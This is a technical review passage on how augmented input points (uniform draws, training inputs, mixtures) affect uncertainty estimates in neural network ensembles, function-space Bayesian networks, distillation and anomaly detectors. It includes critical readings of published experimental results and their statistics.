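During training, a small extra network mixes the features of a training molecule with those of a random number of context points, and the main network learns to predict the training molecule's label from the mixture. An outer training loop adjusts the mixing network using other unlabelled molecules, to which Kim and colleagues gave random labels. After training, the model receives each molecule without any mixing.

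On the task with the largest shift, the full method's error was roughly two thirds lower than that of a version that kept the context points but dropped the outer loop. That version did about as badly as one with neither, so context points alone were not enough, and how the model used them mattered a great deal. Random labels in the outer loop worked about as well as the real ones or better, which is odd enough to be worth repeating on other data.

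Context points are more realistic than uniform draws. Each input here records which substructures a molecule contains, and most random combinations of substructures would not correspond to any molecule. Using context points assumes that future molecules will resemble those in the collection. Chemists may find this more plausible than assuming that future molecules will resemble the few already measured, but it still excludes anything that nobody has put in a collection.

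### Weighting uniform points by their distance from the data

MOD-R keeps the uniform draws and uses the training data only to weight them. For each augmented input, it finds the five nearest training inputs in the current batch and sums the squared distances to them. It divides this sum by the largest such sum in the batch, so the furthest augmented input gets a weight of 1. The weight multiplies the reward for disagreement at that input.

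In the pointwise formula, the threshold for gamma rises from p/q to p/(qw), where w is the weight. With two features, the data in a central square of side 0.5, and a batch of 64 examples, a point drawn among the data typically gets a weight of a few hundredths. Gamma can then be tens of times larger before the models stop fitting the data. The weighting also makes the transition at the edge less abrupt.

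With many features, this benefit mostly disappears because the draws are all about equally far from the data. For the central cube of side 0.5, the average squared distance from a draw to the training points has a relative spread across draws of 0.72/√d, which is 51% with 2 features, 10% with 50 and 2% with 1,000. The result is similar for the five nearest points. In a batch of 64, a typical weight is about 0.8 with 50 features and about 0.95 with 1,000, so MOD-R does almost the same as MOD with a slightly smaller gamma. Losing the benefit matters little, though, because with many features hardly any uniform draws land among the data.

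Jain and colleagues use only the current batch because computing distances to a large dataset would be slow. This makes the weights a rough measure of density. If a separate group makes up 1% of the training data, a batch of 64 contains no members of it 53% of the time and almost never contains five. A point drawn in the middle of that group gets its weight mainly from distances to other groups, so MOD-R treats the area around the group as nearly empty. Changing the units of one feature also changes the distances and therefore the weights.

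### Moving uniform points towards agreement

MOD-Adv alters the position of the uniform points instead of their weight. Its single step towards lower disagreement moves each draw x̃ to

x̃ − α∇V(x̃),

where α sets the size of the step.

Suppose half of the networks predict 0.5 + 0.05(x − 7) in an empty part of the region and the other half predict 0.5 − 0.05(x − 7). They all agree at x = 7, so the ensemble is overconfident there. The disagreement is 0.0025(x − 7)², and a step with α = 5 moves every draw 2.5% of the way towards 7. If the same feature runs from 0 to 1 rather than 0 to 10, a step with α = 0.2 moves a draw 10% of the way towards the point of agreement, while α = 5 moves it past that point to one 1.5 times as far away on the other side. Jain and colleagues searched over values from 0.2 to 5 for their standard regression datasets, which seems wise because the effect of α depends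 so much on the feature's scale.

As written, the MOD-Adv objective rewards disagreement at the point in the region where the networks disagree least. A well-trained ensemble usually agrees most at the training inputs, so following the objective literally would reward disagreement where the networks ought to agree. MOD-Adv avoids this by starting from uniform draws and taking only one step. More steps, or a more thorough search for the minimum, could therefore make the method worse.

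*Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to represent a distribution over functions and penalises its divergence from a prior, a distribution chosen in advance that may favour, for example, smooth or periodic functions. This raises a similar difficulty, because nobody can compare two functions at infinitely many inputs. The paper therefore compares predicted values at a finite set of inputs, called a measurement set. It proves that the divergence between the two distributions over functions equals the largest divergence on any finite measurement set, or the limit those divergences approach if there is no largest.

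This suggests searching for the measurement set with the largest divergence, but models trained that way generalised poorly. The data constrain the function most near the training inputs, so the network's distribution differs most from the prior there, and the search tends to choose points close to the data. Nothing then makes the network follow the prior elsewhere, where the prior was supposed to guide extrapolation.

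### Joining training points and random points

Sun and colleagues therefore build each measurement set from two sources: a batch of training inputs and random points from the part of the input space where they want predictions. They maximise

average log-likelihood on the batch − λ KL(network || prior),

with the divergence computed on the predicted values at both kinds of point together. Including the training inputs makes sense because the prior relates the function's values at different inputs to each other. If it favours smooth functions, a known value at x = 4 limits the plausible values at x = 4.5, and the network can learn this relation only if both points are in the set.

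They also prove that the method finds the exact Bayesian answer under idealised conditions. The measurement set must include all the training inputs and more than one random point. The true answer and the network's possible answers must be Gaussian processes, a family of distributions over functions. The distribution of random points must cover the whole input space, which a uniform distribution over the bounded region does but drawing only from the training inputs does not.

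In theory, λ is one divided by the number of training examples, so the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate. Sun and colleagues note, though, that a larger λ works better in practice, because a small measurement set understates the full divergence. MOD has no rule for reducing gamma as data accumulate, so the practitioner has to lower it by hand or by validation.

Later work uses the same combination. Carvalho, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference*, apply it to images and suggest getting the extra points by adding normally distributed noise to the training images. They describe the prior as dominating far from the training inputs and the data as dominating near them. Reliable uncertainty on unfamiliar images then depends on choosing a meaningful prior over functions. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient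 Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related procedure that repeatedly draws a new measurement set, for example uniformly from the input space, adds it to the training inputs and updates the networks.

### What mixing costs in the worst case

A mixture gives up little of the uniform distribution's worst-case guarantee. Let a share e of the augmented inputs come from the uniform distribution U and the rest from any data-based distribution D, so that

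q(x) = e u(x) + (1 − e) d(x).

Since d(x) is never negative, q(x) is at least e u(x) at every input. Replacing q by this smaller value can only increase the divergence, so for every P_out

KL(P_out||Q) ≤ Σ p(x) log(p(x) / (e u(x))) = KL(P_out||U) + log(1/e).

For densities, an integral replaces the sum. With e = 0.1, the extra divergence is at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, no matter how badly D was chosen. For the DNA sequences, the worst case rises from 10.4 to at most 12.7 nats. It reaches 12.7 if D contains only training sequences and P_out always produces a sequence not among them. The uniform draws become ten times rarer, so covering the region as thoroughly as before takes ten times as many augmented inputs.

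The same argument applies to D. The mixture's divergence from P_out exceeds that of D alone by at most log(1/(1 − e)), which is 0.11 nats for e = 0.1. Making a tenth of the draws uniform therefore loses almost nothing if future inputs follow D. If they don't, the mixture's divergence exceeds that of purely uniform sampling by at most a fixed amount, whereas the divergence for D alone could be infinite. There seems to be little reason to leave out the uniform part entirely when valid uniform inputs are easy to draw.

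The bound concerns only where the points fall, so it doesn't determine whether a given D suits a given requirement. Training inputs are a good choice for Sun and colleagues' method, where the likelihood and the prior together lead to the Bayesian answer, but a poor one for MOD. In the earlier example with squared error, a region from 0 to 10 and training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 4, purely uniform draws leave the fit intact up to gamma = 2.5. If 90% of the draws are training inputs and the rest are uniform, the density of Q among the data rises from 0.1 to 0.235, and the threshold falls to 1.06.

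If the 90% are instead synthetic outliers just beyond x = 4, only the uniform draws land among the data, with a density of 0.01, and fully flexible models keep fitting the data up to gamma = 25. Smooth networks would stop fitting the data at a much lower gamma, because disagreement just past the edge also affects predictions just inside it.

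## Experiments that compare uniform and data-based points

In 2019, Jain and colleagues compared uniformly sampled inputs (MOD) with training inputs (MOD-in) on DNA sequences, tabular data and photographs. MOD usually had the better average score, but most of its leads were small, and the largest came from a few datasets. Other researchers later tested MOD on different data and found no advantage over an ordinary ensemble.

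All the ensembles in the 2019 experiments had four networks. Besides MOD and its variants, Jain and colleagues trained ordinary ensembles, ensembles with adversarial training and ensembles with the negative correlation penalty. They chose each method's settings by its NLL on validation examples from the training distribution.

### Protein–DNA binding

Each of the 38 DNA datasets records how strongly one protein binds to every possible sequence of eight bases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Jain and colleagues made two out-of-distribution test sets for each protein: the 10% of sequences with the strongest binding, and the sequences in which more than 80% of the bases are G or C. For each test set, they trained on 300 of the remaining sequences, validated on another 300, and used the rest as an in-distribution test. They averaged the results over ten runs with new random splits and starting weights.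 The table gives the mean NLL over the 38 proteins.

| Method | Strongest 10%, held out | Strongest 10%, in-distribution | High G and C, held out | High G and C, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.7485 | −0.4266 | −0.6938 | −0.5649 |
| Adversarial training | 0.7438 | −0.4312 | −0.7010 | −0.5740 |
| Negative correlation | 0.7358 | −0.4314 | −0.6805 | −0.5700 |
| MOD-in | 0.7326 | −0.4317 | −0.6948 | −0.5711 |
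| MOD | 0.7153 | −0.4312 | −0.7007 | −0.5729 |
| MOD-R | 0.7225 | −0.4325 | −0.6959 | −0.5720 |

On the strongest binders, MOD had a lower NLL than the ordinary ensemble for 26 of the 38 proteins (p = 0.000017) and a lower NLL than MOD-in for 26 (p = 0.012). The p-value is the probability of a lead at least this large if the methods did not differ. The p-value for the comparison with negative correlation was 0.061, just above the usual limit of 0.05. MOD-R did not differ clearly from MOD.

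Negative correlation and MOD-in reward the same disagreement, so the difference between their scores indicates how much tuning, implementation and chance can affect the results. On the strongest binders, that difference is 0.003, much smaller than MOD's lead of 0.017 over MOD-in. On the sequences rich in G and C, it is 0.014, more than twice MOD's lead of 0.006, which had a p-value of 0.103. The first split therefore gives some evidence that uniform draws work better than training inputs, while the second gives hardly any.

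This task also suits uniform sampling unusually well, because there are few possible sequences and every draw is valid. About one draw in ten is among the strongest binders, so MOD rewarded disagreement at the sequences in the test set, though without using their measured binding. MOD-in rewarded disagreement only at the 300 training sequences.

### How much overconfidence MOD removed

A better NLL may come from smaller errors or from better predicted widths. One can separate the two roughly with the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which Jain and colleagues also report. If an ensemble predicted the same standard deviation σ for every input, its NLL would be

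log σ + 0.92 + RMSE² / (2σ²).

On the strongest binders, the RMSE was 0.2837 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.2802 for MOD. Solving for σ gives about 0.154 and 0.153 respectively, so by this estimate MOD's distributions were no wider than the ordinary ensemble's. MOD's smaller error alone would lower the NLL by about 0.04, slightly more than the observed improvement of 0.033.

MOD-in had almost the same error as MOD, 0.2801, so its worse NLL must come from the predicted widths. Its σ was 0.152, less than 1% below MOD's.

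The calculation is crude, because predicted widths vary between sequences and the figures are averages over 38 proteins. But the remaining overconfidence is much larger than the differences between methods. With errors of 0.28, the best constant σ is also 0.28 and would give an NLL of about 0.15, far below MOD's 0.72. The estimated widths are close to 0.158, the ensembles' error on in-distribution sequences. All the ensembles were apparently about as confident on the strongest binders as on ordinary sequences.

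This may be because Jain and colleagues selected the test sequences by their output. A sequence that binds strongly may differ by only one or two bases from a training sequence that binds weakly, so the test inputs may resemble the training inputs even though their outputs exceed every output in the training data.

The held-out sequences were selected by G and C content, which is a property of the input, but they were easier to predict than the in-distribution test set. MOD's RMSE was 0.117 on the held-out sequences and 0.139 on the in-distribution ones, and every method had a lower NLL on the held-out sequences. The ordinary ensemble's NLL there was −0.69, and a constant σ that matched its errors would have given about −0.71, so there was almost no overconfidence for MOD to correct.

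Jain and colleagues also plotted calibration curves for two of the proteins and two tabular datasets. MOD and MOD-R came closer to the correct coverage than most of the other methods. The researchers chose these four cases because the ordinary ensemble was overconfident on them, so the curves show that MOD can help but not how often it does.

### Combining p-values

On the sequences rich in G and C, adversarial training had a slightly better mean NLL than MOD (−0.7010 against −0.7007), but the p-value for MOD's superiority over adversarial training was 0.007. This discrepancy comes from how Jain and colleagues combined the results for the 38 proteins.

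For each protein, they tested whether MOD's NLL was lower than the other method's, using the differences between paired runs. They then combined the p-values by Fisher's method, which computes

X = −2 (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k).

If the methods do not differ on any of the k datasets, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, so a large X gives a small combined p-value.

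A very small p-value adds a lot to X, while a p-value near 1 adds almost nothing. Suppose MOD wins on one dataset with p = 0.0001 and loses just as clearly on another, with p = 0.9999. X is then 18.4, and the combined p-value is 0.001 in MOD's favour. Testing whether the other method is better than MOD would also give 0.001. A small combined p-value from Fisher's method is therefore evidence that MOD is better on at least one dataset, but not that it is better on average or on most of them.

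### Nine tabular datasets

Jain and colleagues next used nine regression datasets from the public UCI repository. They held out the 5% of examples with the highest outputs, trained on 40% of the data, validated on 10% and used the rest as an in-distribution test set. They again averaged over ten random splits. The table gives the NLL on the held-out examples for five of the seven methods.

| Dataset | Ordinary ensemble | Negative correlation | MOD-in | MOD | MOD-Adv |
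|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | −0.831 | −0.913 | −0.924 | −0.904 | −0.950 |
| Yacht | −1.597 | −1.972 | −1.638 | −1.797 | −1.948 |
| Naval propulsion | −2.580 | −2.618 | −2.057 | −2.729 | −2.629 |
| Red wine quality | 0.133 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.153 | 0.217 |
| Power plant | −1.734 | −1.659 | −1.731 | −1.638 | −1.669 |
| Protein structure | 1.162 | 1.231 | 1.154 | 1.197 | 1.299 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | −1.980 | −2.036 | −1.993 | −1.999 | −2.027 |
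| Boston housing | 1.591 | 1.821 | 0.923 | 0.568 | 1.517 |
| Energy | −1.590 | −1.718 | −1.733 | −1.736 | −1.772 |

MOD beat the ordinary ensemble on six of the nine datasets, and it beat MOD-in on five, though by less than 0.01 on kin8nm and energy. Its average lead over MOD-in depends on naval propulsion and Boston housing. Without those two datasets, MOD-in is ahead by an average of 0.008.

The combined p-value for MOD against MOD-in was 0.000046, but the naval propulsion dataset alone could produce a value that small. If its ten runs are treated as independent, its p-value is about one in a billion. If the other eight datasets showed no difference, with a p-value of 0.5 each, Fisher's method would give a combined p-value of about 0.00003.

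The naval result doesn't look like an effect of unfamiliar inputs, because MOD's lead over MOD-in was almost as large on the in-distribution test (0.62) as on the held-out examples (0.67). Negative correlation, which rewards the same disagreement as MOD-in, scored −2.618 on the held-out examples, much closer to MOD's −2.729 than MOD-in did. The search for MOD-in's penalty weight included 0.01, which would have made it almost an ordinary ensemble. Yet MOD-in did much worse than the ordinary ensemble even on familiar data, so something probably went wrong in its training or tuning.

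MOD's lead on Boston housing is also uncertain because the test set was small and the scores varied a lot between runs. The dataset has 506 rows, so the top 5% is only about 25 houses, and every run tested the same ones. The standard deviations across runs were 0.96 for MOD and 0.73 for MOD-in. MOD's lead of 0.36 is about one standard error if the runs are treated as independent.

Jain and colleagues report that MOD-Adv had the best average rank over the nine datasets. Ranking all seven methods by their published means gives MOD-Adv and MOD-in an average rank of 3.6 and MOD-R 3.7. MOD averages 4.2, ahead of only the ordinary ensemble at 5.0. MOD does so differently on ranks and Fisher's method because ranks ignore the size of each win, whereas Fisher's method is very sensitive to a few clear wins.

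Choosing the held-out examples by output did not always make the test harder here either. On power plant and kin8nm, every method had a lower NLL on the held-out examples than on the in-distribution ones. MOD did better than negative correlation on held-out NLL (combined p-value 0.034) but not on RMSE (0.989), where negative correlation was generally more accurate.

### Choosing which sequences to measure

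Bayesian optimization searches for the input with the highest output by repeatedly choosing which inputs to measure. It tests the ensemble disagreement more directly than the NLL does, because the disagreement helps determine which inputs it measures.

For each of the 38 proteins, Jain and colleagues started with 200 sequences from the weakest-binding 90%. In each of 30 rounds, they trained an ensemble on the measurements so far, scored the candidates by the mean plus the standard deviation of the networks' predictions, and measured the ten with the highest scores. After 500 measurements, about 1.6% of all sequences, they computed the regret, the gap between the strongest binding of any sequence and the strongest found. They ran 20 searches for each protein, with the same starting sequences for every method.

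MOD had lower regret than the ordinary ensemble for 26 of 38 proteins, with a combined p-value of 0.003. If the methods were equally good, at least that many wins would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence of an improvement. MOD beat MOD-in for 19 proteins and lost for 17, yet the combined p-value was 0.002. It beat negative correlation for only 20, with a p-value of 0.001. MOD may have done much better for some proteins, but the counts don't show an advantage over data-based points for most of them.

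The results table gives counts and p-values but not average regret. The paper plots regret for only two proteins, and MOD does better on both, so the typical size of the benefit is unknown. The search also multiplied the standard deviation by 1 for every ensemble. More disagreement within an ensemble makes the search favour uncertain sequences more strongly, and increasing that factor has a similar effect. An ordinary ensemble with a factor of 2 might have done as well as MOD, but Jain and colleagues did not test this.

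### Ages from photographs

The last experiment predicted people's ages from photographs collected from Wikimedia. Jain and colleagues trained on 2,000 images of men and held out the oldest 10% of people. The networks were small versions of an image model called a Wide Residual Network. Over 20 runs, the mean NLL on the oldest people was as follows:

- Ordinary ensemble: 1.310
- MOD-in: 1.263
- Adversarial training: 1.235
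- MOD-R: 1.185
- Negative correlation: 1.173
- MOD-Adv: 1.155
- MOD: 1.129

MOD scored −0.231 on the in-distribution test and the ordinary ensemble scored −0.219, so MOD's improvement on older people did not worsen its fit there.

Jain and colleagues call MOD's improvement over the other methods statistically significant. Assuming the runs are independent, MOD leads the ordinary ensemble by about 2.7 standard errors and MOD-in by about 2.3. It leads negative correlation by only 0.04, which is less than one standard error. Negative correlation and MOD-in differ by 0.09 even though they reward the same thing, so a difference of this size is weak evidence about where to place the augmented inputs.

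It is not obvious why uniform images, which look like static, should help with older faces, and the paper does not propose a mechanism. It reports the NLL and RMSE on the oldest people but not the ensemble disagreement by itself.

The RMSE was 0.388 for the ordinary ensemble and 0.375 for MOD. By the constant-width formula, the smaller error accounts for about 0.13 of the 0.18 improvement in NLL, and slightly wider distributions account for the rest. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from better predictions of older people's ages rather than from greater uncertainty about them. Negative correlation had an RMSE of 0.376 without using uniform images, so they are not necessary for this reduction in error.

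It is unclear why the predictions improved. Rewarding disagreement may have made the networks learn more varied features, so that their errors cancelled more when their predictions were averaged. Static may also have had its own effect, because the networks have to change weights that they also use for faces in order to disagree on static, and some of that disagreement may carry over to older faces. It would carry over to younger faces too, but the training loss would oppose it there. Chance and tuning could also explain part of the difference.

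An experiment could distinguish these explanations by keeping gamma fixed, replacing the static with other synthetic images, and measuring the disagreement on older faces directly. If the kind of image made no difference, the benefit would come from extra disagreement in general rather than from covering the bounded region.

None of these experiments test MOD's main motivation either, which is the computing resources that large ensembles need. Outside the toy problem, Jain and colleagues didn't compare four MOD networks with a larger ordinary ensemble. The training sets were also mostly small, so the results don't show whether MOD still helps when there is plenty of training data.

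### Traffic cameras and image classifiers

de Mathelin and colleagues included MOD among the baselines for DARE, their method that enlarges the networks' weights. They did not include MOD-in, but they did include negative correlation. The task was to count vehicles in images from traffic cameras. A network pretrained on other photographs first turned each image into features, and ensembles of five small networks made predictions from those. They chose gamma on held-out data, as Jain and colleagues suggest, and ran every test five times.

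The experiments tested three changes in the images: new cameras, large buses that block much of the view, and rain on the lens. On new cameras, MOD's out-of-distribution NLL was 6.24, compared with 6.04 for the ordinary ensemble and 5.97 for negative correlation. On the bus images, MOD and the ordinary ensemble both scored 3.66, and negative correlation scored 4.02. In rain, the scores were 2.32 for MOD, 2.25 for the ordinary ensemble and 2.30 for negative correlation. These results give no sign that MOD improves on the ordinary ensemble, but they don't show that it is worse, because the standard deviation of its score on new cameras was 0.89.

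MOD did not improve calibration either. The expected calibration error, which averages the gap between stated and observed coverage, was 0.29 for MOD and 0.28 for the ordinary ensemble on both new cameras and buses. In rain it was 0.15 for MOD and 0.12 for the ordinary ensemble.

They also trained image classifiers and measured how well uncertainty separated familiar images from those of another dataset. When the familiar images were small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and the unfamiliar ones were handwritten digits, the AUROC was 60.8% for MOD, 62.7% for the ordinary ensemble and 68.9% for negative correlation. In the other three dataset pairings, MOD was within half a percentage point of the ordinary ensemble.

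One explanation is that validation chose a small gamma. MOD's in-distribution NLL on the traffic images was within 0.02 of the ordinary ensemble's in all three tests, which fits a penalty with little effect. Another is that the network inputs have so many features that uniform draws land far from any real image. De Mathelin and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they may have tuned MOD less carefully than its inventors would have. Still, they followed the published advice, and a practitioner who did the same could expect similar results.

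DARE did much better on new cameras and buses, and it uses no augmented inputs. A later method from the same group also uses none, and spreads the networks' weights as widely as the training data allow. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* that this method came in the top three in every configuration of an out-of-distribution detection benchmark with more than thirty competitors. Good uncertainty estimates away from the data therefore do not seem to require augmented inputs.

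### Measurement points for Bayesian networks

The choice of points has a clearer effect in work on Bayesian neural networks with a prior over functions. Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, changed only the source of the measurement points in each method. These are the inputs at which training compares the network's predictions with the prior, as in the method of Sun and colleagues.

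Cinquin and Bamler tested three methods. In FVI, the method of Sun and colleagues, the divergence from the prior is infinite for most useful priors, because a network with finitely many weights can represent only a small part of the functions that such a prior allows. Cinquin and Bamler's own method, GFSVI, therefore uses a modified divergence that is always finite. TFSVI avoids the problem by deriving its prior over functions from a distribution over the network's weights.

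For each method they tried three kinds of measurement points:

- "Random" takes half the points from the training images and draws the other half uniformly, with a pixel range twice as wide as that of the data.
- "Random pixel" builds an image by taking each pixel from the same position in a randomly chosen training image.
- "KMNIST" uses real images of handwritten Japanese characters.

The first experiment used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for training and tested whether uncertainty could separate digits from pictures of clothes. The second used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, for training and digits as the unfamiliar images. Detection accuracy is the share of images correctly classified as familiar or unfamiliar by the best single cut-off on the uncertainty. The table gives both accuracies in percent.

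| Training data and method | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: random pixel | Accuracy: KMNIST | Detection: random | Detection: random pixel | Detection: KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, GFSVI | 99.2 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 86.8 | 98.0 |
| MNIST, FVI | 97.6 | 98.8 | 94.3 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 89.1 |
| MNIST, TFSVI | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 88.7 | 86.1 | 89.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, GFSVI | 91.0 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 85.3 | 86.7 | 99.7 |
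| Fashion-MNIST, FVI | 91.0 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 92.5 | 84.2 | 97.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, TFSVI | 90.9 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 77.9 |

For GFSVI and TFSVI, the choice of points changed classification accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points, but it changed GFSVI's detection accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Testing these methods only on familiar images would therefore show almost no reason to prefer one kind of point, even when the choice made a large difference on unfamiliar images. FVI's accuracy varied more, from 94.3% to 98.8% on digits.

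KMNIST points helped GFSVI in both tests and FVI in one, but slightly reduced TFSVI's detection accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. On familiar images of clothes, GFSVI was also less well calibrated with KMNIST points than with random points. Its expected calibration error rose from 0.020 to 0.042, and its average log-likelihood (higher is better) fell from −0.260 to −0.294.

GFSVI's largest gain was 14 points, when the unfamiliar images were digits, compared with 6 points when they were clothes. Handwritten characters look a lot like handwritten digits, so the KMNIST images were unusually close to P_out in the digits test. A practitioner who doesn't know P_out can't count on finding inputs that resemble it so closely.

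Random points gave better detection than random-pixel points in five of the six rows. This is modest evidence that uniform draws can be useful even for images. But half of the random points were training images, and the test can't separate the two halves' contributions.

For tabular data, Cinquin and Bamler used 500 uniform points for GFSVI and TFSVI. For FVI they used 50 uniform points and 450 training inputs, as Sun and colleagues had done. They measured how well each method separated test rows from rows of an unrelated dataset about songs. On 11 datasets, GFSVI had an average rank of 1.5, TFSVI 1.9 and FVI 2.4. Uniform points can work well on such data, but the three methods also differ in other ways, so the ranking doesn't show that uniform points are better than FVI's mixture.

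### Noise for teaching a small network

Augmented inputs can also be labeled with another model's outputs. In knowledge distillation, a small network learns to imitate a larger one's predictions, usually on the training inputs. In *On-Device Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also trained the small network to imitate the large one on augmented inputs, so that it learns how the large one behaves away from the training data.

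The experiments used seven image datasets with 2,000 images each for training and validation. The test images showed the same classes in different contexts, such as a new background or viewpoint. Ordinary distillation reached an average accuracy of 47.4%. Adding Gaussian noise to the images did not improve on this, and small adversarial steps did worst of the alterations. The best alteration mixed two others, averaging images with each other and pasting part of one image into another, and raised the accuracy to 50.5%.

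Zhou and colleagues conclude that altered images should differ from the training images but still overlap with their distribution. They tested this by cutting images into pieces and shuffling them. Accuracy fell from 48.3% with 4 pieces to 46.9% with 16 and 40.5% with 64. Strong shuffling was much worse than using no altered images. Images from one of the other datasets also gave worse results than ordinary distillation.

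Adding Gaussian noise did help with speech. On recordings of short spoken commands from new speakers, it raised the result of ordinary distillation from 64.8% to 66.7%. Silencing small parts of the recordings did slightly better, at 67.1%. Noise may be more realistic for recordings than for photographs, since real recordings often contain it.

These tests added noise to real inputs rather than drawing whole inputs uniformly. Uniformly sampled pixels are even less like photographs than images cut into 64 pieces, so they would probably do badly here, but Zhou and colleagues did not try them.

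Images from another dataset helped GFSVI detect unfamiliar inputs but made distillation worse. GFSVI needs the network to be uncertain on unfamiliar images, so images from another dataset are suitable. In distillation, a small network with limited capacity has to reproduce a large network's predictions. If it uses that capacity on images unlike any it will meet, it may reproduce the predictions less well on the images it does meet.

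## Treating uniform points as anomalies or as inputs of unknown class

MOD trains the networks only to disagree at uniform points. Other methods train a model to give a particular output there. An anomaly detector can treat every uniform point as an anomaly and learn to separate them from normal data. A multiclass classifier can treat uniform points as inputs of unknown class and learn to give every class the same probability.

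### What a classifier learns from uniform anomalies

The practitioner labels the training inputs normal and the uniform points anomalous, then trains an ordinary classifier on both. Some uniform points get the wrong label, so it isn't obvious that this works. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) worked out what the classifier learns.

Let p(x) be the density of the normal data, q the constant density of the uniform points, and s the share of normal examples in the training set. Near an input x, the proportion of training points with the label "normal" is

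s p(x) / (s p(x) + (1 − s) q).

The classifier with the fewest errors chooses "normal" wherever this proportion exceeds one half, which means wherever

p(x) / q > (1 − s) / s.

The right-hand side, which they call ρ, is the number of uniform points per normal example. The ideal classifier therefore finds a level set of the normal data's density, meaning the set of inputs where that density exceeds a constant. Wrong labels do no harm at an input if normal examples outnumber uniform points near it.

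The simplified calculation for MOD gave the same rule, with gamma in place of ρ, so the thresholds match those in the earlier example, where the region runs from 0 to 10 and the inputs are Gaussian with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. The ideal classifier accepts inputs between 3.3 and 6.7 when there are equal numbers of uniform points and normal examples, and between 2.3 and 7.7 when there is one uniform point per ten normal examples. It rejects everything when there are more than four uniform points per normal example, because p never exceeds 4q.

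A detector can still work when it is trained on too many uniform points. The proportion above rises with p(x) for every value of ρ, so the ideal classifier always ranks inputs in the same order. The practitioner can move the cut-off away from one half or give the normal examples more weight in the loss.

### Comparing detectors without real anomalies

Steinwart and colleagues considered it a main problem of anomaly detection that practitioners had no way to measure how well a detector finds the level set. Their solution is the classification error, which equals

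(share of normal inputs rejected + ρ × share of the region accepted) / (1 + ρ).

Held-out normal inputs estimate the first share, and uniform draws estimate the second. In the example with ρ = 1, accepting inputs from 3.3 to 6.7 gives an error of 21%. The wider interval from 2.3 to 7.7 gives 27%, and the narrower one from 4 to 6 gives 26%. A series of classifiers provably approaches the lowest possible error exactly when the volume of the wrongly assigned part of the region goes to zero.

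Measuring mistakes by volume works poorly with many features. Even a boundary that is far too wide encloses only a tiny share of the region, as in the earlier cube example, so a tighter detector barely reduces the classification error.

The level set also depends on the distribution that supplies the artificial points. Suppose a feature runs from 1 to 1,000, the logarithms of the normal inputs are uniformly distributed, and there are as many artificial points as normal ones. If the artificial points are drawn uniformly in the feature itself, the ideal classifier rejects every input above 145, which includes 28% of the normal ones. If they are drawn uniformly in the logarithm, the two groups have the same distribution and the classifier can't separate them. Steinwart and colleagues point out more generally that the practitioner defines what an anomaly is by choosing both ρ and the reference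 distribution. They consider the uniform distribution reasonable without further knowledge, but their method also works with any distribution that can be sampled, even if its formula is unknown.

### Sipple's detector

Sipple used this approach with neural networks and with random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Sipple accepted the wrong labels on the argument that uniform draws seldom land among the data when there are many features. The detectors were trained on 30 to 60 uniform points per observed point. With few features, that ratio can be too high for a cut-off of one half. In the cube example with 4 features, p/q among the data is only 16, which is below that ratio.

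The table gives mean AUROC in percent. AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks inputs, so the cut-off doesn't affect it. One-class SVM fits a boundary around the normal data. Isolation Forest cuts the space at random and treats a point as unusual if a few cuts isolate it. The extended version makes the cuts at random angles.

| Dataset | Features | One-class SVM | Isolation Forest | Extended Isolation Forest | Uniform points, random forest | Uniform points, neural network |
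|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover | 10 | 53 | 85 | 93 | 80 | 86 |
| Shuttle | 9 | 93 | 96 | 91 | 93 | 96 |
| Mammography | 6 | 71 | 77 | 86 | 85 | 84 |
| Mulcross | 4 | 90 | 88 | 66 | 94 | 99 |
| Satellite | 36 | 51 | 67 | 71 | 65 | 73 |
| Smart Buildings | 7 | 76 | 71 | 80 | 95 | 93 |

The neural network with uniform points averaged 88.5% over the six datasets, compared with 81.2% for Extended Isolation Forest, but it did clearly worse than that method on Forest Cover. Sipple chose every method's settings by AUROC, which requires labelled anomalies, so someone without them would probably get somewhat lower scores.

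The large lead on Smart Buildings may also be partly due to the test's anomalies, which are room temperatures outside the two setpoints. Independent uniform draws usually put the temperature outside the setpoints too, so the classifier trains on many examples of the same fault it is tested on.

The method has also worked outside benchmarks. Google ran the neural-network version on over 15,000 climate-control devices and power meters in 145 office buildings. It retrained the models periodically to follow the seasons, and facilities staff reviewed the alerts daily. More than 44% of the anomalies led to a technical support call for faults such as stuck dampers and failing sensors. Most of the others came from unusual rooms, such as laboratories. These figures don't measure how many faults the detector missed.

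### Network attacks

In *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on many more features. They used NSL-KDD, a standard dataset of network connections with 41 features each. Three of these features are categorical, and coding each category as a separate 0-or-1 feature brings the total to 119. They trained on 53,875 normal connections and the same number of uniform points, using only valid categories for the uniform points. The test set contains 9,711 normal connections and 12,833 attacks of four kinds.

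When Zhou and colleagues tested the classifier on fresh uniform points, its accuracy levelled off as the training set grew, as their theory predicts. But for two of the four kinds of real attack, accuracy fell with more training data. The classifier scored many attacks above the cut-off for normal connections. The researchers suggest that it had learned to recognise realistic connections, which include real attacks. They therefore raised the cut-off until the classifier rejected 5% of held-out normal connections, after which accuracy on real attacks also levelled off.

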